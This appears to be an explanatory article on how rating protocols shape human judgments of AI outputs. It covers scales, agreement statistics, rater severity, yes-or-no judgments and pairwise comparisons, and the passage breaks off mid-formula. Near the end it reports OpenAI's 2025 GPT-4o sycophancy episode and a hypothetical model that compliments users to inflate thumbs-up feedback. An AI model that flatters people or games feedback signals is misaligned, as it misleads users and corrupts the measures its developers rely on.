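# How the Design of a Rating Task Shapes Human Judgments of AI Outputs

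## What a rating protocol decides, and how its results are judged

In human evaluation, people called raters examine what an AI system has produced and record how good it is. Developers need this because most requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum, but a summary of a contract can be good or bad in many ways, so someone has to read it. The design of the raters' task is called the rating protocol. It covers what they see, what question they answer, which answers they may give, in what order the material comes and what help they get.

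### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, sorts raters into domain experts, trained annotators, crowdworkers and end users. The right choice depends on the quality being rated. A layperson may find a medical answer coherent and reassuring but miss a dangerous omission, so rating clinical safety calls for clinicians. End users are better judges of whether a product satisfies them.

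Many professionals now do paid rating and training work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar workers to teach their own jobs to AI models. Other raters are members of the public who vote while using a chatbot. By mid-2026, the public comparison site Arena had collected more than 82 million votes from more than 700 million conversations, according to its *$100M in eight months*. Most conversations evidently produce no vote, so the data come from people who chose to vote.

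Arena turns its votes into a public ranking of models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site that the French government runs to gather French-language prompts and preferences.

Developers also train AI systems on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjust the AI system until its outputs score well with the reward model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this optimises the system to produce what raters endorse. The reward model can learn raters' habits that have nothing to do with quality as well as their sound judgments.

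A third use is to check automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared such a judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The judge and the reviewers agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 19 pairs, but on which was better creative writing in only 12. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people score a sample of texts that an automated judge had already scored. On a five-point scale, the judge scored texts written with GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and texts written with Claude models 0.16 points above it.

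### The parts of a protocol

A designer must decide how many outputs a rater sees at once. Raters who see two outputs together can compare them, even if the task doesn't ask them to. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers two outputs together but collected a separate score for each, because earlier work had found that raters agree best on absolute scores when they can see several outputs. The researchers showed only two because they expected five full texts to overload people.

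The protocol also sets the question raters answer. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" can produce a different winner than asking "Which answer is better?", and raters who are asked only which is better must decide for themselves how much accuracy counts.

The answers a protocol allows also affect its results. On Arena, according to the site's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes before learning the models' names. The site, formerly called LMArena, has also let voters declare a tie or say that both replies are bad. A comparison tool from NVIDIA offers five grades of preference, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", plus "both bad" and skip buttons. Without the "both bad" button, a rater who faces two useless replies may still pick a winner, and that vote looks like any other win in the data.

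Order covers both the position of each output on the screen and the sequence of items over a session. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) advises shuffling both, so that "A" does not always mean the same model. Session length varies widely. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) allowed each crowdworker at most 20 judgments, whereas *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 51 lawyers a queue of 30 legal tasks with three assessments each, though the lawyers could skip tasks outside their field. A separate section covers the fatigue that long sessions cause. Aids are anything the rater may use, such as a checklist, a reference answer, a search engine or a suggestion from a model.

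### One pair of answers under four formats

An invented example will serve from here on. A user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a healthy adult can take in a day.

The short answer correctly gives the paracetamol dose as two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, with no more than 4 grams in 24 hours. It leaves out the warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

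The polished answer runs to several well-organised paragraphs. It gives the same single dose and spacing, includes the warning about cold remedies and explains what the drug does to the liver. But it wrongly gives the daily limit as 6 grams.

| Format | On the screen | Question | One plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | one answer | How good is this, from 1 to 5? | short 3, polished 5 |
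| Binary judgment | one answer | Is everything in it correct? | short yes, polished no |
| Pairwise comparison | both answers | Which is better? | polished |
| Rubric | one answer and four items | Does it state the right single dose, the right spacing, the right daily limit, the cold-remedy warning? | 3 of 4 each |

A different rater could fill in the last column differently, especially one who did not know the daily limit and did not look it up. The rubric produces a tie because it counts every item equally. If the daily limit carries three points and the other items one each, the short answer wins by 5 to 3. The binary question in the table is about correctness, while the pointwise question is about overall quality. When two formats give different results, the cause may be the wording of the questions rather than the format.

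Wu and Aji created a real version of this pair. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying length, factual errors and quality of English, and corrected answers by hand where the model had failed to include the intended errors. Raters chose between answers or called a tie, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. Among crowdworkers, correct answers of about 50 words had a rating of 970, while answers of about 100 words with one minor factual error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, had a rating of 1074. Among experts, the ratings were 1029 and 1137. Either gap predicts that the longer, flawed answer would take about 65% of the points against the shorter, correct one, with a tie counting as half a point.

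In the same data, adding one minor error to a correct 100-word answer lowered its score from crowd raters by roughly 17 points, while halving its length lowered the score by roughly 121.

### Latent quality, noise and bias

Statistical models of rating assume that each output has a latent quality, an unobserved value that lies behind the answers people give. In the simplest version,

rating = latent quality + bias + noise.

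Noise is variation that averages out. One rater is in a generous mood, another misreads a line, and the same person may score the same output differently the second time. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. Very high and very low ratings were more consistent than those in the middle.

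Bias is a systematic shift in ratings that remains however many people answer. *compar:IA* warns that, in its own data, replies that are longer, more confident, more conversational or contain more emojis may win votes over equally informative ones. Suppose that individual ratings of the polished answer have a standard deviation of one point, and that its length and finish raise every rating by half a point. The noise in the average falls to 0.2 points with 25 raters and 0.1 with 100, but the average stays half a point too high, so hiring more raters under the same protocol only narrows the uncertainty around a wrong number.

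The equation assumes that there is one latent quality. This is reasonable for a question such as a drug's maximum dose, where disagreement means that somebody is mistaken, but much less reasonable for a poem or a joke. The 2026 review of human evaluation argues that disagreement on such tasks can reflect legitimate differences of perspective, and that researchers should keep it in the data and report it.

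### Agreement, corrected for chance

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer. A raw percentage flatters them, because two people who mostly say "yes" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the share that luck would produce. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 answers are factually correct:

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
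| Rater 1: no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They match on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says "yes" 80% of the time. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say "yes" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both "no" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68 expected by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

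κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so it can handle any number of raters, missing answers, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Kappa depends on how evenly the answers are split as well as on how often raters agree. If the same two raters had split their answers evenly between "yes" and "no", with 40 shared answers of each kind, they would still have matched on 80 of 100, but kappa would have been 0.60. Elangovan and colleagues doubt that the correction for chance is always fair. If careful raters check every answer in a mostly correct set, little of their agreement is due to luck, but the correction still lowers their score. Researchers commonly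 treat ratings with an alpha below 0.67 as unreliable, and the average in studies of generated text has been about 0.62. Elangovan and colleagues recommend interpreting any such score in light of the task's difficulty and alongside the plain percentage of agreement.

In the creative-writing comparison, agreement between the automated judge and human reviewers was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078 for creative quality, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Each pair had only one human reviewer, so we can't tell how much more closely a second human would have agreed with the first.

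### Close agreement on the wrong answer

Ratings are valid if they track the quality they are meant to measure, and raters can agree on ratings that are not valid. For example, two raters might compare 100 pairs of answers and always pick the longer one, which appears on the left in half the pairs. They would agree on every pair, so their kappa would be 1. If the shorter answer was better in 60 of the pairs, both raters would be wrong 60 times.

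Hosking and colleagues found a milder form of this in real data. Their crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error as present or absent. The workers were clearly paying attention, because when one of the two outputs on the screen belonged to a different prompt, they rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed well, with scores from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, a measure related to kappa but less affected when one answer is very common. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or hesitantly, and annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Compared with these annotations, the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are fallible too. Still, when raters share a trust in confident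 prose, they agree more but their ratings are less valid.

Raters can also share a bias even when their individual judgments are very noisy. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers and experts barely agreed on individual pairs (kappa 0.08), yet both groups ranked the long, flawed answers above the short, correct ones.

### Measuring the effort of judging

Cognitive load is the mental work a judgment requires. Researchers estimate it from the time raters spend on each item, the effort they report and the errors they make.

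The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. It has six scales, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) used a version in which people mark each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) cut each scale to seven points and added a reminder that "perfect" was at the low end of the performance scale, the reverse of what many people would expect. The questionnaire is itself a pointwise rating, so people can make the same mistakes on it as on any other.

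Researchers can detect raters' errors with check items, whose right answers they know beforehand. Some check items test attention, like the mismatched outputs that Hosking and colleagues added. Others test competence, like the "exam set" that Elangovan and colleagues suggest for finding raters who lack the knowledge for the job.

Time is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an output against a rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs. Comparing may be easier, but Yang and colleagues allow that the lawyers may also have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. A rater who picks the polished paracetamol answer in fifteen seconds might be a pharmacist who read all of it and still preferred it, or someone who stopped reading before the daily limit. A check item can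 help distinguish the two if it contains the kind of error that a hurried reader would miss. A mismatched prompt is too easy to spot. Forcing raters to wait doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers spend at least 20 seconds before submitting, and the crowd still hardly distinguished correct answers from slightly wrong ones of the same length.

### Testing a protocol without a true score

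Nobody can test a protocol by comparing its results with the true quality of the outputs, because any list of quality scores comes from some protocol. Yang and colleagues argue that each method of assessment is itself a definition of quality, so none can be the neutral standard for judging the others. They describe three other ways to test a protocol.

Agreement between raters is the one measure that researchers can always compute. It reveals vague instructions and careless work, but not errors that the raters share. The same limit applies when people validate an automated judge. The three raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* worked from the judge's own rubrics, so if a rubric left out something important, both the judge and the raters would have missed it.

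An outside criterion is a fact established independently of the ratings. Researchers have paired correct with incorrect answers to see whether a judge picks the correct one, and have compared pairwise judgments of mathematics work with ordinary examination marks. Official dosing guidance would settle the daily limit of paracetamol, but not how much a missing warning should lower a rating. Some fields have no usable criterion. A court's ruling is a poor test of a legal brief, because strong briefs can lose on bad facts and weak ones can win when the law is on their side.

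The remaining substitute is to build outputs that differ in quality by design and see whether raters recover the difference. The paracetamol pair is a small example, and the legal test in *JudgmentBench* is a large one. The method depends on how well the outputs are constructed. In the legal test, the better outputs also tended to be longer, so a rater who simply preferred longer answers would have seemed to recognize quality. Wu and Aji guarded against this by producing every kind of answer, correct or flawed, at both 50 and 100 words, so their data can separate the effect of errors from the effect of length.

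## Rating one output at a time: scales and yes-or-no judgments

To rate an answer 3 out of 5, a rater forms an impression of how good the answer is, then decides which number that impression deserves. Two people can form the same impression and still pick different numbers, so statistical models of pointwise rating treat the two steps separately.

### From an impression to a number

In the threshold model, perceived quality is latent quality plus noise:

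x = q + e

Here q is the output's latent quality, e is noise, and x is how good the output seems to the rater at that moment. The rater chooses an answer by comparing x with personal thresholds. On a five-point scale, which has four thresholds, the rater answers 1 if x is below the lowest, 5 if it is above the highest, and 2, 3 or 4 depending on which two it falls between. A binary judgment has one threshold, and the rater answers "no" if x is below it and "yes" if x is above it.

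We assume the noise follows a bell curve. The latent scale has no natural units, so we set the noise's standard deviation to 1. Suppose the short paracetamol answer has a latent quality of 0.5. The table shows the chance of each score from three raters who perceive the answer equally well but place their thresholds differently.

| Rater | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
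| Typical | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% |
| Severe | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% |
| Avoids extremes | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0% | 7% | 62% | 30% | 1% |

The severe rater's thresholds are all one unit higher than the typical rater's, and that alone lowers the average score from about 3.5 to about 2.5. A lenient rater's thresholds are all lower. The rater who avoids extremes keeps 1 and 5 for exceptional cases. When an output is excellent, with a latent quality of 2, the typical rater scores it 5 on 69% of occasions, while the rater who avoids extremes does so on only 16%. Psychometricians call this habit centrality. It compresses the scores, so good and bad outputs look more alike than they are.

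The model also explains why repeated ratings are least consistent in the middle of the scale. A middling output has thresholds close by on both sides, so slightly different impressions can produce different scores. If the typical rater scores an output of latent quality 0 twice, the two scores match 27% of the time. At a latent quality of 3, they match 87% of the time, because nearly every impression is above the top threshold.

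The drawback of that consistency is that the scale hardly separates good outputs from excellent ones once most of them clear the top threshold. Raising latent quality from −0.5 to 0.5 lifts the typical rater's average by 0.95 points, but raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 lifts the average by only 0.16. Real ratings often cluster at the top of the scale. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users scored their own conversations with chatbots from 1 to 5, and 44% of 3,608 conversations got a 5.

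Reducing a scale to yes or no also loses information, and how much depends on where the threshold falls. If the binary threshold is in the middle of the typical rater's scale and an output's latent quality is exactly at that threshold, a yes-or-no answer retains 64% of the information in the rater's impression, while a five-point score retains 91%. It would therefore take about 143 binary judgments to estimate the output's quality as precisely as 100 five-point ones. If the output is 1.5 units above the binary threshold, nearly everyone says yes, and the answer retains only 27% of the information, compared with 78% for the five-point score. These figures assume that the researcher knows where the thresholds are.

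The extra steps help only if raters use them in order. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of 50,070 social media comments that people rated for hatefulness, mostly on questions with five possible answers. The collection's creators found that several sets of answers did not work as ordered steps. They merged answers, leaving four for the questions about insult and attack, three for humiliation, and two for status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. In their model, when the thresholds between answers are out of order, some answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment, so it adds little except noise.

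Agreement scores don't always reveal this fault. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate the same kind of comments, the thresholds for the violence question were badly out of order, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758.

### Estimating how severe each rater is

Researchers can estimate severity from the ratings themselves. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For neighbouring scores k−1 and k, it says that

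log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where θ is the output's latent quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρ is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for the higher score. A threshold in this model is the point at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely, which differs slightly from the cut-off described above, but a higher ρ again moves all of a rater's thresholds up together. Some versions give each rater a separate set of thresholds. *VetScore* (2026) does this for people who judged how harmful claims in veterinary answers could be.

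*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the version with personal thresholds to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on four questions with seven-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources, a sign that the rater stayed in the middle of the scale.

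Most of the other raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. The instructions probably contributed, because a summary with no incorrect or misleading statements earned a 7 for accuracy, while any unsupported statement, however small, limited the score to 5 at most. The accuracy question was therefore close to a yes-or-no judgment, with the lower scores showing how badly a summary had failed.

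Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. By plain averages, T5 was the best AI model, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of news. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The severe rater who kept to the middle of the scale had scored one of the two feedback-trained models.

The evidence for the new ranking is weaker than the evidence about the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate one model that included all the sources, so they fitted a separate model to each source's summaries. They present the work as a proof of concept. The method also can't separate harsh raters from poor outputs if one group of raters scores only outputs that nobody else scores.

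### How uneven assignment reverses a result

Suppose a lenient and a severe rater both think model A is 0.4 points better than model B. The lenient rater gives A an average of 4.4 and B an average of 4.0, while the severe rater gives A 3.0 and B 2.6. Each rater scores 100 outputs, but the lenient one happens to get 20 from A and 80 from B. The severe one gets 80 from A and 20 from B.

| | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Average |
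|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.4 (20 outputs) | 3.0 (80 outputs) | 3.28 |
| Model B | 4.0 (80 outputs) | 2.6 (20 outputs) | 3.72 |

Model B wins by 0.44 points even though both raters prefer A. If each rater rated 50 outputs from each model, A would win by 3.7 to 3.3.

Training does not remove such differences between raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional raters marked errors in translations. Each rated roughly the same number of segments from every translation system, so their scores should have been similar. But the scores differed from the average by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

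The simplest protection is to decide who rates what. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of doing this, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to translated segments. They drew subsets of the ratings to imitate smaller studies, then checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. For English–German, giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this stability compared with unrestricted assignment. It also worked better than giving each rater the same number of outputs from every system, since a rater may be strict about one subject and relaxed about another.

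Riley and colleagues also found that rating many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. But they warn that a more stable ranking can be less accurate. Their raters were professionals who knew the task well, so the finding may not apply to crowdworkers.

### What standardising repairs and what it removes

If the ratings are already in, a researcher can standardise them. This means subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation:

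z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

In the example, the lenient rater's 100 scores average 4.08 and the severe rater's 2.92. If both have a standard deviation of 0.8, the lenient rater's standardised averages are 0.4 for A and −0.1 for B, and the severe rater's are 0.1 and −0.4. Weighting these by the number of outputs gives 0.16 for A and −0.16 for B, so A is ahead again.

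However, the gap is too small. Both raters see a difference of 0.4 points, or half a standard deviation, but standardising recovers only 0.32. Most of the outputs the severe rater scored came from the better model, which raised that rater's average, and the calculation treated part of the increase as leniency. In the extreme case, one rater scores only model A and averages 4.2, while an equally strict rater scores only model B and averages 3.2. Standardising sets both averages to zero, which removes a real difference of a full point.

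*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examines the human ratings in a yearly machine translation competition. On one of the competition's rating platforms, the organisers standardised each batch separately, even if the same person had rated several, so a score's standardised value depended on the others in its batch. In a batch with raw scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 becomes 0. If the other scores are 0, 25 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. Such shifts could easily happen in the competition because some batches contained deliberately damaged translations or human ones. When Knowles simulated changes to the set of competing systems, the presence of very good or very bad systems could change the order of the rest.

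Standardising scores can change which system ranks first. In a crowdsourced evaluation with sound, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that one translation system ranked first by raw averages and another by standardised averages. A human translation that should have ranked first came last, both with sound and without it. Standardising makes scores from harsh and lenient raters comparable, but it can't fix scores that don't reflect quality.

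Riley and colleagues recommend this adjustment only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had ignored their advice on assignment. A better basis for adjusting scores is a calibration set, a batch of outputs that every rater scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined such sets from the 2022 competition and found that people used a 0–100 scale very differently even for identical translations, so the differences had to come from the raters.

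### Whether anyone should average the scores

The threshold model does not require the thresholds to be evenly spaced. A rater of medical answers might reserve 1 for dangerous advice and use 4 and 5 to separate plain good answers from elegant ones. The step from 1 to 2 would then cover a much larger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5. Such ratings are ordinal, meaning that only their order is known. Taking an average treats them as interval data, in which equal steps represent equal differences.

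The numeric values assigned to the points on a scale can change the result of a comparison. Suppose every answer from model A gets a 3, while half of model B's answers get a 5 and the other half get a 1. Both models average 3. But if a 1 is really worth 0, a 3 worth 8 and a 5 worth 10, the same ratings average 8 for A and 5 for B.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, make the fullest case against averaging. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on generated text treated ordinal ratings as interval data, and only one justified doing so. Standardising the ratings doesn't help, they point out, because it stretches a rater's whole scale by one factor and leaves uneven steps uneven. An average also lets many pleasant outputs make up for a few intolerable ones. A company may be unable to use a public chatbot that sometimes produces offensive text,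 however high its average rating.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging scores can reverse a rater's preference even when the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose a rater perceives quality from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Half of model X's outputs have a quality of 4.0 and half 2.0, so they score 4 and 2. Half of model Y's have a quality of 3.1 and half 2.1, so they score 4 and 3. X has the higher average quality, 3.0 to 2.6, but Y gets the higher average score, 3.5 to 3.0. This can happen only when the true averages are less than one scale point apart, which is common because most new models improve only a little on the last.

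They also ran an experiment in which people judged stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They expected raters to prefer each larger version to the next smaller one, and to tell human stories from the smallest model's but not from the largest's. Averages of five-point ratings matched two of these five expectations. When the same raters instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to another, the results matched all five. This is evidence against the usual practice, but the test assumes that the expectations were right. The alternative also changed the question as well as the scale.

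The threshold model suggests that rounding is a smaller problem than the X and Y example implies. In the middle of the scale, the typical rater's average score rises almost linearly with latent quality. Noise pushes an output sometimes just over a threshold and sometimes just under it, so most of the rounding error cancels. Model Y gains so much because its outputs always land just above a whole number. Rounding is a bigger problem when scores cluster near the top of the scale or the steps are very uneven.

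Averages have also given similar results to other methods in practice. According to Knowles, the translation competition switched from rankings to averaged 0–100 scores in 2017 because the two had correlated highly the year before. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) add in *Contrastive ESA* that anyone can understand an average, which shows how good a system is, whereas a fitted statistical model places the system on a hidden scale that is hard to interpret. Fitted models also make their own assumptions, such as that a single quality underlies all the ratings.

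Comparing averages is reasonable when the same people rated the models and the gap is large. When the gap is only a tenth of a point, it is worth checking whether the result holds if the scores are spaced differently. Publishing how often each score occurred is easy and lets readers see how many ratings were 1s, which an average doesn't show.

### Evidence on the design of scales

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as a slider from 0 to 100, as one remedy. They also recommend showing every rater an example of the best and the worst possible output, so that the ends of the scale mean the same to everyone. This can work for translation, but for stories there is no single best possible output to show.

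A wider range of numbers does not by itself make people more consistent. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six test collections on three scales, in random order. Reliability for the average of all 12 raters, measured by a coefficient on which 1 is perfect, was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. Averaging over so many people hides most individual differences, but the same figures imply a reliability of roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one rater, which also shows no gain from the finer scales.

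The material being rated mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability ranged from 0.881 for answers to questions that invite common misconceptions to 0.978 for judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Agreement between the students and a panel of automated judges was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 on the three scales. Raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7, even on the 0–5 scale, so the study tested the range of numbers but not how many separate steps a scale should have.

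Zouhar and colleagues tested a scale's steps and the descriptions of its scores in a small experiment with professional translators, who judged English–Japanese translations from four sources. In the existing method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks errors in one translation and then scores it on a slider from 0 to 100. The instructions describe four points, such as 66 for a good translation with small issues. Their new method, cESA, can show several translations at once, but in this experiment it showed only one. Scores moved in steps of 5, and the instructions described five bands. For example, a score from 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision before use.

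| | ESA | cESA, one output |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two raters, in points | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Average difference between a rater's own repeated scores | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Time per segment, in seconds | 151.0 | 167.3 |
| Stability of the ranking (1 is best) | 0.964 | 0.962 |

With the new method, raters agreed more closely with one another and marked more errors, but they took 11% longer. The change in how well they agreed with their own earlier scores is within the margin of error. Zouhar and colleagues' figures show practically no change in stability, which is how well a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, though they describe it as higher. With only four sources to rank, there was little room for improvement.

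The raters said they liked both the steps and the descriptions. The closer agreement can't be attributed to either one alone, because the new method also had clearer guidelines, colours on the scale and a detailed tutorial. Differences in points can also shrink simply because people use a narrower part of the scale. The experiment supports describing the levels when scores need to mean the same thing to different raters, but it gives no reason to expect a better ranking of models.

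### Yes-or-no judgments: ability and threshold

Scales are a poor fit for some questions. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine had used agree–disagree scales to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete. They recommend instead breaking an answer into single facts and checking each one, much like the yes-or-no items in a rubric.

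A binary judgment still has a threshold, and raters place it differently. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a rater's threshold from the ability to tell good outputs from bad. Suppose raters decide whether answers are acceptable, and the researcher already knows which ones are. Bad answers have a perceived quality that averages 0, good ones an average of d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the less the two groups overlap. It comes from two shares:

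d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of bad answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the center of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The threshold is the z of the share of bad answers the rater accepts, with the sign reversed.

| Rater | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
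| Ben | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Cem | 84% | 69% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling good answers from bad, but Ben demands more before saying yes. In a batch that is half good and half bad, both are right about 76% of the time. If 90% of the answers are good, Ana is right 82% of the time and Ben only 71%, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that Ana is more skilled. Cem accepts the same share of good answers as Ana but can barely tell good from bad, which shows only in Cem's ratings of the bad answers. Ben could rate as Ana does if told what standard to apply, whereas Cem would need training, more time or a reference answer.

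Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. Confident prose may make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or it may make people readier to judge a text error-free, which would lower the threshold. Telling these apart requires knowing how often raters reported errors in assertive texts that had none.

The share of bad outputs can move the threshold too. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should say yes whenever the answer is more likely good than bad, which puts the threshold at

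t = d′/2 + ln(share bad / share good) / d′

With a d′ of 1.5 and equal numbers of good and bad answers, the threshold is 0.75 and the rater accepts 23% of the bad ones. If only one answer in ten is bad, the best threshold falls to about −0.7, and the rater accepts 76% of them. The rater can still tell good answers from bad as well as before, but bad answers are now so rare that a doubtful one is probably good. As AI models improve, raters who aim for accuracy may therefore let through a larger share of the remaining errors. Task designers can counter this by telling raters how much each kind of mistake counts. If wrongly accepting an answer counts nine times as much as wrongly rejecting one, the best threshold returns to 0.75.

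Real raters may become stricter after seeing good outputs. The organisers of the translation competition, whom Knowles quotes, say that judges "calibrate" their use of the scale to the general quality they see. A rater who has read twenty excellent answers may therefore find an ordinary one disappointing. But poor surrounding text can also lower scores. Knowles and Lo found that people gave slightly lower scores to a repeated sentence after they had seen damaged translations earlier in the same document, though the damage may have made the sentence itself read worse.

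Whichever way the threshold moves, the share of "yes" judgments for a batch of strong outputs can't be compared with the share for a batch of weak ones. Researchers can calculate d′ and the threshold for each batch if they add the same known good and bad outputs to every batch. They need to add only a few, because many planted errors would change how common bad outputs are.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down and silence

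Many chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most users can also leave a reply unrated, so the judgment has three possible outcomes. In the threshold model, a user has one threshold for praising a reply and another for complaining about it. Replies that fall between the two thresholds get no rating.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data depend on which users choose to respond. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 replies satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users respond, the developer gets 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, so the apparent success rate is 50% when the true rate is 80%. Suppose the model then starts complimenting people on their questions, which satisfies no more users but raises the response rate among satisfied users to 2%. Thumbs up double to 160 while thumbs down stay at 80, and the apparent success rate rises to 67%.

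OpenAI ran into trouble with such data in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

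In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. The company considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Other changes in the update affected how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data are a likely cause, but not proven to be the only one.

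OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before release, with thumbs feedback as one of the measures, and the results looked good. If people reward agreeable replies with a thumbs-up, they will do so in a trial as well as in training data, so good results could not rule out the problem. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

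## Comparing outputs: what pairwise choices and rankings measure

A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer different scores and still agree that it is better than another. A rater's personal standard doesn't affect a pairwise choice if it applies equally to both outputs. Pairwise comparisons produce a list of wins and losses, and researchers need a statistical model to turn it into scores.

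### From two impressions to a win rate

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published such a model in 1927. It keeps the noisy impressions of the threshold model, but the rater forms one of each output and chooses whichever seems better, so the rival output takes the place of the threshold. If the noise in each impression is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and

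P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / √2)

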